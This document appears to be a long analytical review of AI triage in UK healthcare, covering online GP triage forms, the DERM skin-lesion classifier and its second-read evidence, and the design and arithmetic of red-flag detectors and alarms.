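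The evaluation by Shaw and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, will examine how services adopt and use AI triage. It will not measure how many emergencies the tools miss. Over nine months, ending in January 2027, the team will review the literature and the products on sale, interview patients, staff and suppliers, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like. They will also examine how the NHS App tool should work alongside NHS 111 and the systems that practices already have. The findings are due more than a year before the national deadline for the app, early enough to influence it.

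### Swedish and Icelandic clinics

Other countries have had similar experiences on a small scale. Alamoudi and colleagues report that the Icelandic model for respiratory symptoms improved the sorting of patients by risk. They also cite a study of Swedish primary care by Siira and colleagues, which found three obstacles to AI triage: sceptical professionals, clinics that were not ready for digital tools, and poor integration with patient records. Clinics that overcame these obstacles trained their staff, developed the system jointly with the supplier and had leaders who took part in the work. Even where staff thought the AI saved time, complicated patients and gaps between computer systems still created work and safety concerns.

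Most of these deployments are at an early stage or cover only a few conditions. A system for coughs and sore throats is easier to test than one that accepts any request, because researchers can list in advance the dangerous illnesses it must not miss.

### Patients whom online triage serves less well

Online triage can fail patients before a model processes their request. Shaw and colleagues list limited digital skills, language barriers, disability and unstable internet access among the causes. Some forms time out before slow typists finish, and others are hard to use for people with poor eyesight or unsteady hands. A review cited by Alamoudi and colleagues found that younger, richer and more educated patients use online consultations more. Age is also a major cause of serious illness, so the patients it is most important to assess correctly are often those least likely to find online triage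 easy to use.

In the Visiba study, patients over 60 had about a quarter of younger patients' odds of reporting higher satisfaction (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.52). Patients who dislike the questions may abandon them or answer carelessly, although dissatisfaction is not itself a triage error. Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, which campaigns for older people, has warned that patients who are in pain or confused might misreport their symptoms, according to UKNIP. Pain and confusion can also be signs of an emergency, so the form can become less reliable when its accuracy matters most.

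Automation may also help some of these patients. Murray argues that if people who like the app use it, staff have more time for those who want to ring. This works only if the practice keeps its staff on the phones instead of moving them to a growing online inbox. The NHS has promised to keep the existing routes open, and libraries offer help with the app. Software can also work in several languages, and some patients may find it easier to tell a machine about an embarrassing problem. Patchs was trained on requests typed by patients, and it correctly classes "struglin for breth" as urgent or worse. A patient who writes this way might struggle with a fixed form that uses medical terms. Still, in a Health Foundation survey reported by Pulse, only 49% of the public were willing to use the NHS App tool.

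Little is known about whether the models work equally well for all patients. Alamoudi and colleagues found that few studies report accuracy by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation, and reviews of symptom checkers report that the tools often disagree with clinicians about patients with several illnesses or a different first language. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that services set a limit, such as a gap of five percentage points in sensitivity between groups, and review the model whenever the gap exceeds it.

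Detecting such gaps takes a lot of data. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 95% in one group from 90% in another, a study needs about 430 urgent cases in each group. If 6.5% of requests are urgent, that is about 6,600 requests per group. The target for the Manchester trial is 2,928 urgent cases, so a minority making up a tenth of the patients would contribute about 290, divided between practices with and without the AI. Brown and colleagues plan to compare delays by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and use of a language other than English, but acknowledge that the trial has less power to show whether the AI helps some groups more than others. They will examine that question only if the AI has an overall effect, so they could miss the harm if the system helped most patients and harmed a minority by a similar total amount.

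## Filtering specialist referrals: the skin cancer pathway

A filter on referrals can reverse a GP's decision that a patient needs a specialist, and in England software already does this for suspected skin cancer. UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, according to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

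GPs refer readily because they get little training in dermatology and many have no dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument specialists use. The resulting queue is long. In 2023/24, more than 650,000 people joined the urgent pathway in England, and 120,000 of them waited longer than the standard 28 days for a diagnosis or an all-clear, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

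Still, a 6% risk of cancer is six times the risk of an emergency in the earlier example of 10,000 requests. A filter that overrules the GP needs a good reason, and the best one is information the GP did not have, which in the skin cancer pathway is a magnified photograph.

### From photograph to discharge

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is an image classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics. After a GP refers the patient, a photographer, nurse or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, then uploads the images. DERM assigns each lesion to one of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intra-epidermal carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a scaly patch that can become cancerous), atypical mole or benign. If a lesion has features of more than one class, DERM chooses the most severe, even if another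 is more likely.

If DERM classes every lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with the results and advice to seek help if a lesion changes. Otherwise an NHS dermatologist reviews the images remotely and decides what to do, which may include discharging the patient. The algorithm changes only when the company releases a new version.

At most hospitals, a dermatologist reviews every discharge that DERM proposes. *Evidence-Based Evolution*, a presentation by Dovey, the company's commercial director, describes two NHS trusts that have dropped this step: Chelsea and Westminster, and West Suffolk.

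DERM cannot assess every lesion. A trial registry entry that Syfrah reproduces excludes lesions on the palms, soles, lips and genitals, under a nail, on hairy skin, or in an area of scarring or tattoos. It also excludes lesions wider than the lens and lesions already biopsied or treated. In the company's NHS data, about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible.

These limits protect patients, since lesions on the palms and soles carry a higher risk of cancer and normally go straight to a dermatologist. DERM's accuracy figures therefore apply only to the three-quarters of lesions that are eligible. The protection depends on the person taking the photographs, who must recognise an ineligible lesion and notice any others the GP did not mention.

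### Accuracy on the lesions it accepts

Two British studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same patients. The dermatologists assessed images in DERM-005 and saw the patients in person in DERM-003. The table gives the results for detecting any skin cancer, with 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity.

| Study | Assessor | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% |
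| DERM-005 | Dermatologist, remotely | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% |
| DERM-003 | DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% |
| DERM-003 | Dermatologist, in person | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM detects fewer cancers than dermatologists do. This does not show that it detects as many, and neither study tested for equivalence. The interval for DERM in DERM-005 is compatible with it missing 15% of cancers. In DERM-003, about 44% of the lesions were cancerous, so the patients were quite unlike those on the urgent pathway. That study also relied on a single dermatologist's opinion to diagnose lesions that were not biopsied.

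Comparing the two as alternatives is also a problem because DERM usually assesses lesions before a remote dermatologist does, so both have to detect a cancer for it to be treated. In DERM-005, DERM missed 6% of cancers and the dermatologists missed 3%. The two in sequence would catch 94% if DERM missed every cancer that the dermatologists missed, and 91% if their misses did not overlap. Both figures are below the 97% that the dermatologists caught alone. A filter in front of a dermatologist cannot increase the number of cancers found among the referred lesions unless it also changes how the dermatologist works, for instance by leaving more time for each case.

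Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, criticise a company-backed economic model for assuming the opposite, that adding a triage step improves sensitivity. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) published their report, an edited version of the assessment they wrote for NICE. They searched the literature in November 2023, so the report and the NICE guidance largely describe the same evidence.

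The report's most useful figures come from company data on patients in Birmingham and London. DERM had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4% for any skin cancer. If it worked autonomously, it would discharge about 5,230 of every 10,000 cases it assessed, including 80 with cancer, which gives a negative predictive value of about 98.5%.

About 20 of those 80 would have a melanoma or a squamous cell carcinoma, and most of the rest a basal cell carcinoma. This split matters more than the total because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads or kills, while melanoma can do both. Five-year survival for melanoma falls from almost 100% at stage 1 to 30% at stage 4. No single cost ratio therefore fits both a missed melanoma and a missed basal cell carcinoma, and a sensitivity for "all skin cancer" mostly reflects how well basal cell carcinoma is detected.

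Walton and colleagues rate all the accuracy studies they assessed at high risk of bias in patient selection, because the researchers excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions, including some that are hard to photograph. The studies also used older versions of DERM than the one now in use, and patients discharged by a dermatologist had no further tests. Walton and colleagues therefore consider the accuracy of the whole pathway, from DERM to the final decision, largely unknown.

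In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, report newer data from the company on 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. Its sensitivity was 97% for melanoma and 98% for the other two main cancers. DERM still cleared about 59 of the 1,889 melanomas in the data. These figures don't cover the 22.5% of lesions that had no known outcome.

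### The wrong benchmark for melanoma

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the firm Edge Health, proposes that an autonomous filter should have a negative predictive value of at least 99% for melanoma. Dermatologists who saw patients in person reached 98.9% in a pooled analysis of published studies, and DERM reached 99.8%.

Melanoma is rare even among urgent referrals, which makes this an easy target. According to Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, an independent analysis by Edge Health covered 33,693 lesions, of which 835 were melanomas, or 2.5%. Suppose that a filter has a specificity of 65%. Out of 10,000 such lesions, 248 are melanomas and 9,752 are not, and the filter clears 6,339 of the 9,752. If it also clears 62 of the melanomas, a quarter of them, its negative predictive value is

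6,339 / (6,339 + 62) = 99.0%.

A filter that missed one melanoma in four would meet the benchmark. DERM does far better, but a later product might not, and the white paper's standard is intended to apply to other products too. The company's own targets are more demanding because they include a minimum sensitivity of 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. The company based these targets on the published literature and agreed them with its clinical advisers.

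### NICE's change of mind and NHS England's conditions

NICE's committee first recommended more research. In the draft guidance, NICE said that some evidence on autonomous use raised concerns about missed or delayed diagnoses, and that a second read could reduce the risk. After the consultation, a panel that hears complaints about NICE's procedures found that the committee had not followed the framework for early assessments. The panel cited the committee's own findings that DERM did not appear to miss more cancers than dermatologists, that autonomous use could roughly halve referrals to them, and that services had ways to limit the risk.

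NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) therefore allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while it collects more evidence. An earlier recommendation was to wait because DERM's accuracy was uncertain. The same uncertainty remained in 2025, but it was given less weight relative to the harm caused by the existing queue.

NHS England supports this and sets out how hospitals should do it. Patients should receive information and give consent before DERM analyses their images. Hospitals should consider starting with a second read, and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients with black or brown skin should get a second read for the whole three years. Hospitals should also collect data with Skin Analytics, under the guidance of an independent group.

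NHS England sets no numerical threshold for "local confidence", such as a minimum number of reviewed discharges or a maximum number of missed cancers. A hospital can become confident in its photography and paperwork within months, but confidence about missed cancers takes much longer because few occur at any one hospital.

The rule on skin colour has a better basis. No patients in DERM-003 were black, and only 1% in DERM-005 were. NICE reports that DERM missed no cancers in the company's recent data on people with black or brown skin, but this offers limited reassurance. Walton and colleagues describe a published set of 94 such lesions with a final diagnosis, which included one basal cell carcinoma and one intra-epidermal carcinoma. DERM referred both, but two cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity reliably. It recognised only 39 of the 88 benign lesions in that set. Skin Analytics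 maintains that DERM is properly regulated to discharge patients of every skin type, but it offers the extra review that NICE recommends.

### Dermatologists' objections and the replies

The British Association of Dermatologists' *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Interventions* (2022) welcomes AI that is "appropriately regulated and governed". But in December 2022 the association released a critical letter about the use of AI for urgent referrals. Skin Analytics, the maker of DERM, said in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that it was "extremely disappointed" and listed its attempts over two years to talk to the association.

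Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) reported that in one quarter, 11% of urgent skin cancer referrals (17,454 patients) were waiting more than four weeks for a first assessment. These delays are a strong argument for reducing waits, but the figures don't show how many cancers DERM misses.

In a survey of consultant dermatologists in Leicestershire, only 17% of respondents agreed that lesions DERM had classed as benign needed no review by a dermatologist, though nobody reported how many consultants had been asked. Clinical experts also told NICE that a dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the whole skin and find a cancer that the GP did not refer, but they accepted that few clinics now have time for this.

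They also pointed out that DERM recognises only certain kinds of benign and pre-cancerous lesion. A patient whose rash or sore is not cancer may still need treatment, and may have to join the routine queue for it instead of getting it at the urgent appointment. If many patients do, the filter frees little time because it moves work from the urgent list to the routine one.

The replies to NICE's draft, collected in its *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, are based on the shortage of dermatologists. Skin Analytics argued that a second read or a remote consultation still uses a dermatologist's time, so only autonomous use adds capacity. NHS England agreed, and added that patients come to harm on the routine list because GPs have mistakenly put many melanomas there. It cited data suggesting that up to 48% of skin cancers are found through the routine pathway.

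That figure is overstated. NHS England's white paper describes it as unvalidated and applies it to every route other than the urgent one, including routine GP referrals. The validated figure for 2018 was 37%, and 23% of melanomas came from routine GP referrals. Even 23% is a lot of melanomas in a slow queue. If autonomous use shortened that queue, it could lead to more cancers being found there than were missed on the urgent pathway. But this would happen only if hospitals spent the time they saved on routine referrals, and NICE found the overall effect on capacity uncertain.

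### What the second read found

The best evidence on the second read comes from an evaluation funded by the Department of Health and Social Care. Unity Insights and the University of Surrey studied 9,649 patients at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023. NIHR ARC KSS's summary, *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, reports that second readers overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges, or 36%. It doesn't give the total, but these figures imply about 2,094 proposed discharges. The table shows what happened to the overturned cases.

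| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| DERM proposed discharge | about 2,094 |
| Second reader agreed | about 1,340 |
| Second reader overturned the discharge | 754 |
| – trust dermatologist then discharged the patient | 307 |
| – patient stayed under assessment | 447 |
| Cancers found among the 754 | 7 |

The seven cancers are 0.9% of the overturned cases, or one in 108. But dermatologists had to read all 2,094 cases to find them, or 299 cases for each cancer. Because there were only seven cancers, the true rate could be anywhere between about one cancer in 145 cases read and one in 745.

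According to NICE, Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, and a remote review by NHS staff costs £8.20. At those prices, the second reads cost about £35,600, and the trust dermatologists' reviews of the 754 overturned cases cost another £6,200. The total is £41,800, or about £6,000 per cancer. This excludes the cost of further hospital care for the 447 patients who stayed under assessment. If that care cost £100 per patient, the cost per cancer would double to about £12,000.

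Most of the seven were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, so at most three were anything else. Each of those three would have cost at least £14,000 to find, even excluding the later assessments. That cost would be worthwhile for a melanoma, but it is harder to justify for a slow-growing cancer that the patient would probably have noticed and reported within the year.

Removing the second read has a small advantage in the evaluators' economic models. The return in secondary care would rise from £1.70 to £2.00 for every pound spent, and in a separate model, costs and health effects were slightly better at every site. The evaluators call the second model broadly inconclusive because of inconsistent data, and it would be unwise to rely on such a small difference.

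Lost capacity is the larger drawback of the second read. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of urgent referrals, or 195,000 people a year. If second readers checked all of these patients, overturned 36% of the discharges and found one cancer per 299 patients checked, they would return about 70,000 cases a year to hospital dermatologists and find about 650 cancers. Dovey reports that West Suffolk discharged 11% of patients with the second read and 22% without it.

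Trust dermatologists discharged 41% of the patients these second readers sent back, so the second readers were clearly not approving discharges at a glance and were, if anything, too cautious. A dermatologist reviewing a photograph for the company has little to gain by agreeing to a discharge and much to lose if it proves wrong.

The number of cancers the second readers missed is less certain. The evaluators found no sign of wrongly discharged patients returning within six months, but basal cell carcinomas grow slowly, and a patient who has just heard that a lesion is benign may wait longer than that. The assessors who advised NICE estimated from data in Leicester that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which means catching three of every five cancers that DERM misses. If second readers caught the same share at these four sites, the seven cancers they found would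 imply that they missed about five more among the 1,340 patients cleared by both DERM and a second reader.

The rates in other data differ widely. In the figures from Walton and colleagues, about 1.5% of the cases that DERM would discharge were malignant. At that rate, 2,094 discharges would include 32 cancers. At the 0.5% rate in the company's latest data, they would include about ten. Differences between patients, versions of DERM and definitions of cancer may explain some of this. Until someone reconciles the figures, a hospital cannot know whether its second read would find one cancer in 300 reviews or one in 70.

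### Monitoring without a second reader

In the company's latest data, a dermatologist had second-read every lesion, which made it possible to find the missed melanomas. A hospital that moves to autonomous use loses both this check on the patient and the main way of measuring DERM's sensitivity. Published sensitivity could even rise afterwards, because undetected misses would not be counted.

NHS England has commissioned a study, Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM*, that could provide some of the missing evidence. It will use the routine records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 NHS trusts, half of them from services that use DERM. It will compare autonomous use of DERM, DERM followed by remote review, remote dermatology alone, and direct urgent referral. Researchers from the NHS and universities will analyse the results independently of Skin Analytics. The study was still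 in set-up in mid-2026, although the three-year period for collecting evidence began in 2025.

Hospitals chose their own pathways, so differences in patients or staffing could look like effects of DERM. The study is large enough to measure missed cancers overall, provided the records follow discharged patients for long enough. It may include too few cancers in black and brown skin to show how often DERM misses them. If 6% of the 100,000 patients in the DERM group have cancer, there will be 6,000 cancers. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups make up less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, which suggests fewer than 30 of the 6,000, unless the study draws on areas with many more such patients. Even with 30 cancers and none missed, the study could not exclude a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

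### Referral letters and interviews

A language model that vets referral letters would do a similar job to DERM with much less information. DERM overrules the GP using a photograph that the GP usually could not take, whereas a model that reads only the letter has less information than the GP who wrote it. The GP may have referred the woman with the headache because of how she looked or how she described the onset, and then written two lines that mention neither. Models tend to assume that a patient doesn't have a symptom if the letter doesn't mention it, so a short letter could make her seem at lower risk than she is, and a second reader who sees the same letter would lack the same information.

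Interviewing the patient before the specialist visit is more like taking the photograph, because it adds information. The AMIE study in Boston tested this before urgent appointments, and researchers in China have tested PreA, a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. As long as every patient still sees the doctor, the chatbot's role is advisory. A trial under that condition can show whether consultations become shorter or better, but not how many ill patients the chatbot would turn away if it were used as a filter.

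Other features of the skin pathway are hard to reproduce in general medicine. Staff can see that a lesion is on the sole of the foot and exclude it, but they can't easily tell from a letter about headaches that the case falls outside what the developers tested. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is cancer, but no test settled the diagnosis for many of the complaints in the Boston study. Clinicians usually have weeks to discover a mistake about skin cancer, but may have less than a day if the patient has a bleed in the brain. Checking a transcript takes longer than checking a photograph, so a second read would probably cost more than £17.

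The arithmetic of the second read does carry over. Before deciding whether to stop the second read, a service can count how many proposed discharges its clinicians review, how many they overturn and how many serious illnesses they find. It can also avoid a weakness in the evidence on DERM, where nobody tested the patients whom a dermatologist discharged. For a trial period, the model could run in the background, as the Manchester researchers plan for Patchs, while every patient still saw the specialist. The specialists would then diagnose the patients whom an autonomous filter would have sent away.

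## Red-flag detection and escalation

A red flag is a symptom, sign or piece of history that raises the chance of a dangerous condition enough to require prompt assessment, such as the sudden onset of a headache. Language models can underestimate urgency even when they have the relevant facts, so a patient filter needs a separate check that can escalate a patient regardless of what the main assessment concludes. The protection this gives depends on which red flags the check looks for and what happens after it raises an alarm.

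### Choosing the flags

Most red-flag lists come from clinical guidelines, which differ a great deal. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* summarises a review of 16 guidelines on back pain in primary care. Together they listed 46 different red flags for cancer, fracture, infection and cauda equina syndrome (pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine).

One way to shorten such a list is to keep only what the guidelines agree on. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* describes a system whose designers extracted 141 features from ten North American guidelines. They merged descriptions of the same thing, such as "neck stiffness" and "meningeal signs", and ended up with seven red flags. One is thunderclap onset, meaning pain that peaks almost at once. Another is the worst headache of the patient's life, but only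 in patients aged 40 or over. The 41-year-old woman with the headache has both, but at 39 she would have had only the first. Papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve at the back of the eye, is also on the list, but a system that only talks to patients cannot check for it.

Agreement between guidelines shows that experts consider a flag important. Researchers have to follow patients with and without the flag to find out how well it predicts disease.

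### How much a flag raises the risk

*Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (2009) studied 1,172 patients with acute low back pain at primary care clinics in Sydney. Clinicians recorded the answers to 25 red-flag questions, and the researchers followed the patients for a year. Eleven patients (0.9%) had a serious cause, in eight cases a fracture, but 80.4% had at least one red flag. A filter that escalated everyone with a flag would have escalated 942 people. At most 1.2% of them would have had a serious cause, hardly more than in the whole group.

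Using their own judgement at the first visit, the clinicians identified five of the 11 cases and made six false-positive diagnoses. Escalating every patient with any red flag could have caught the other six cases, but with 925 more false alarms, or about 154 for each extra case. Escalating this widely is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 154 times as bad as a false alarm. A service might accept that ratio for an infection near the spinal cord, but probably not for most vertebral fractures.

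Individual red flags differ widely in diagnostic value. The table shows figures from *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* for detecting cancer in patients with back pain. The likelihood ratio is the number by which a flag multiplies the odds of disease.

| Red flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 50 | 71.7% | 32.6% | 1.06 |
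| Unexplained weight loss | 8.2% | 95.6% | 1.87 |
| History of cancer | 32.0% | 95.6% | 7.25 |
| History of cancer and weight loss together | 2.5% | 99.8% | 10.25 |

Suppose that 0.2% of patients with back pain have cancer in the spine, and that the service escalates patients whose probability of cancer is above 0.5%, the threshold if missing a cancer is 200 times as bad as a false alarm. A history of cancer raises the probability to about 1.4%, which is enough to escalate by itself. Weight loss raises it to 0.37% and age over 50 to 0.21%, so neither is enough alone. A filter that weights every flag equally will produce most of its alarms from flags like age, which carry almost no information.

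Requiring two flags together makes an alarm more likely to indicate cancer, but the combination in the table misses 97.5% of the cancers. *When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?* reports that a 2017 review assessed seven flags for cancer and found acceptable accuracy for only two: a history of cancer and high clinical suspicion. A filter that works before any clinician sees the patient cannot use the second, because it depends on a clinician's judgment.

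The best-known list of red flags for headache is SNNOOP10, from *Red and orange flags for secondary headaches in clinical practice* (2019). It includes fever and other systemic symptoms, a history of cancer, neurological deficits, sudden onset and older age. *Sensitivity of the SNNOOP10 list* tested it at an emergency department in Madrid, where its sensitivity for high-risk headaches was 100% (lower confidence limit 90.2%). Its area under the curve was only 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The hospital had already triaged these patients as urgent or worse, so the result may not apply to patients with milder-looking headaches, whom a filter might send home. Among emergency patients more generally, nearly everyone with a harmless headache has at least one of the common flags.

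### Four alarm designs

A service can look for red flags in four main ways, which differ in what sets off the alarm and who hears about it.

| Design | Trigger | Who gets the alert | How soon someone can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory questions | A "yes" or a skipped question | The patient, and staff if the service forwards it | At once, if the patient follows the advice |
| Fixed rules on the patient's words | A listed word or phrase | The patient, and staff through the inbox | At once for the patient, or when staff open the inbox |
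| Second model reading the conversation | A message that the model rates as dangerous | The patient and a clinician | When the clinician opens the alert |
| Live monitoring | The judgement of the clinician watching | That clinician | Within seconds |

Mandatory questions, asked before free conversation starts, are the only automatic design in the table that obtains information the patient has not volunteered. Records from a German hospital suggest how much this could matter. *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department* examined the notes of 1,020 patients who came to the University Medical Center Rostock with headache between 2013 and 2016. None covered all nine red flags on the researchers' list. Only age and fever were in every record, because they were part of the admission routine. A history of cancer appeared in 4.4%, and none of the notes recorded whether the patient had a thunderclap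 headache. Doctors may have asked about the other red flags without writing down the answers.

Mandatory questions still depend on patients answering honestly and accurately. Patients may also hurry through a long list, so the service should limit mandatory questions to red flags that justify an alarm on their own and ask about the others later. It should never treat a skipped question as a "no".

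Fixed rules on the patient's words need little computing power, and clinicians can inspect them, but they depend on spelling and phrasing. A rule for "struggling to breathe" would miss the Patchs patient who typed "struglin for breth", and a rule for "chest pain" that ignores negation would raise an alarm at "no chest pain". Zhou and Li used keywords to find likely emergencies among online messages, and lowered the score of messages that seemed to describe past events. They aimed for similar numbers of messages from each of four keyword groups, but only 8.7% of the 300 messages in their evaluation set were emergencies. If a quarter of those messages came from the emergency group, at least about two-thirds of that group were false alarms. Their rules were meant to enrich a sample rather than protect patients, and they used the doctors' replies, which a filter would not have.

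A second language model can take context into account. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Grow Therapy, an American company, used in more than 350,000 conversations between therapy clients and an AI coach. While the coaching model writes its reply, the second model checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is low, the system asks the client about safety and offers resources. If it is high, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

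The system also unnecessarily sent people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company changed the thresholds after clinicians noticed this, and reports fewer false alarms with no loss of detection. Three of the five authors work for the company, and the paper includes neither a miss rate nor therapists' response times. A client who writes at night may have only the crisis line until morning. Panic is particularly hard to assess in general medicine because a racing heart and shortness of breath can also come from a heart attack or a clot in the lung.

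Live monitoring gives the fastest response, but the AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues needed one physician per conversation. A physician who watches an entire interview could have conducted it, so this design suits a trial better than a service short of doctors. Attention also fades, and Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

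### Silence after the alarm

If a service shows an alert only to the patient, its involvement ends there unless someone checks what happened next. About three in ten callers whom NHS 111 told to go to an emergency department did not go within 48 hours. If patients with real emergencies went at the same rate, a detector that caught 98 of 100 emergencies would get about 69 of those patients to hospital. People who feel very ill are probably more likely to go, but the gap between emergencies detected and patients reaching hospital would still be large.

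An alert to staff needs a named recipient, a time limit and a second person who takes over if nobody responds within that limit. The limit should depend on the flag. A thunderclap headache needs action within minutes, so the patient should get emergency advice on screen while staff try to phone them. A history of cancer with new back pain can usually wait for a clinician to read the case that day. If nobody responds in time, the safest default is to keep the more urgent disposition, because the lack of a response doesn't show that the patient is well.

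Patients can also leave before an alarm has had any effect. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) lists this among the risks to test for, describing a patient who wants to end the conversation before hearing critical safety information and has no adequate follow-up arranged. To limit the harm, a filter can take a phone number and location at the start and run its checks after every message, rather than only on completed interviews. Then, if the woman with the headache mentions the suitcase and closes the app, the filter can still raise an alarm and the service can ring her.

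The same list includes patients who understate serious symptoms, invent symptoms to gain some benefit, or test the system to find its thresholds. If people learn that a particular answer gets them a same-day appointment, some will give it even when it is false. The flag then becomes less informative, even for patients who answer honestly.

### Two detectors, and what they both miss

Suppose detector A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and detector B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If their errors are independent and either can escalate a patient, an emergency is missed only when both detectors miss it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of emergencies. The combined sensitivity is therefore 98%. Both detectors clear 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of non-emergency patients, so the other 28% trigger false alarms. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10,000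 requests with 100 emergencies.

| Rule | Emergencies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 1,980 |
| B alone | 80 | 990 |
| Either | 98 | 2,772 |
| Both must agree | 72 | 198 |

Adding B to A finds eight more emergencies but raises 792 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra emergency. This is a good trade if missing an emergency is considered 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

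Now suppose that A misses its ten emergencies because those patients never mention the crucial symptom. B works from the same text and misses them too, along with ten others that A catches. Together they still catch only 90, so B adds nothing except false alarms. A mandatory question that drew out the symptom from eight of the ten would raise the total to 98.

Real pairs will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, the share of emergencies that both miss is

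0.02 + 0.12ρ.

With a correlation of 0.3, for example, they would miss 5.6% and catch 94.4%.

A service cannot identify the emergencies that both detectors miss by comparing the detectors with each other. If their errors are independent, it can estimate how many both missed by multiplying the number that only A caught by the number that only B caught, then dividing by the number that both caught. With 18 caught only by A, 8 only by B and 72 by both, the estimate is 18 × 8 / 72 = 2, which is correct. When both detectors miss the same emergencies because the patients left out the symptom, A alone catches ten, B alone catches none and both catch 80, so the estimate is zero even though both missed ten.

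### Language models as detectors

Language models seem better at finding red flags than at acting on them. When Srirag and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 extract red flags from triage conversations, the number that both models found rose with urgency. In conversations written by clinicians, it averaged 5.0 in the most urgent cases and 0.8 in the least urgent. In simulated conversations, the averages were 3.8 and 1.8. These counts do not show how many flags the models missed.

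A filter could use the model only to find red flags and use fixed rules to determine the response. Clinicians could inspect the rules and set a separate response for each flag. The rules would have to weight the flags. Even the least urgent simulated cases averaged 1.8 flags, so escalating on any flag would produce too many alarms.

Using more models is less promising because the six in the study tended to make the same mistakes. Their majority vote also got worse as the clinician-written conversations went on.

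A model may be a poor check on its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how consistently ten models applied a concept between producing an answer and later judging it, and compared this with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. This association across ten models is not direct evidence about triage, but it is a reason to distrust a filter whose only safety check is the same model reading its own advice.

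### Crisis messages in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct users at high risk of suicide to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. According to Mount Sinai, the message appeared inconsistently, sometimes showing up in lower-risk scenarios but failing to appear when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", since a specific plan signals more immediate danger.

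The press release doesn't say how many of these messages were tested, and the test's 60 scenarios were spread across 21 medical specialties, so the failures may come from very few cases. Their cause is also unclear. But an alarm that stops when the danger increases is a serious fault, and an average detection rate can hide it. A detector that catches 95 of 100 lower-risk messages but none of five that describe a plan still has an overall sensitivity of about 90%.

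Developers can test red-flag detection before release with pairs of messages that differ only in how serious the danger is. If the system flags the milder message, it must also flag the more serious one. The test also works for physical illness, where one message might describe a fever and the other the same fever with confusion.

### Alarm fatigue

Staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. In the example with two detectors, either of which can escalate, staff receive 2,870 alarms for 98 emergencies, or 29 per emergency, compared with 23 when A is used alone. If the extra alarms led staff to dismiss nine of the 98 emergencies, the service would act on 89, one fewer than if it used A alone and staff dismissed none.

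There is little direct evidence on how staff respond to alarms from AI triage, but doctors don't always act on red flags they find themselves. *When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?* reports a review of 31 studies with 1.2 million patients, in which doctors failed to arrange appropriate imaging in 65.6% of cases with red flags. Some of those doctors probably knew that most of the flags are weak evidence of serious disease. But a clinician who has learned to ignore age over 50 as a flag may also overlook a history of cancer if the AI displays both as the same alert.

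A system can produce fewer alarms by removing weak flags or responding to them less urgently. Grow Therapy's tiered system, for example, asks the client a further question when concern is low. Raising the threshold for every flag would also reduce alarms, but it would miss some of the strong flags.

### Safety-netting

When every detector has missed an emergency, the patient may still recognise it. For a diverted patient, safety-netting may be the last protection left.

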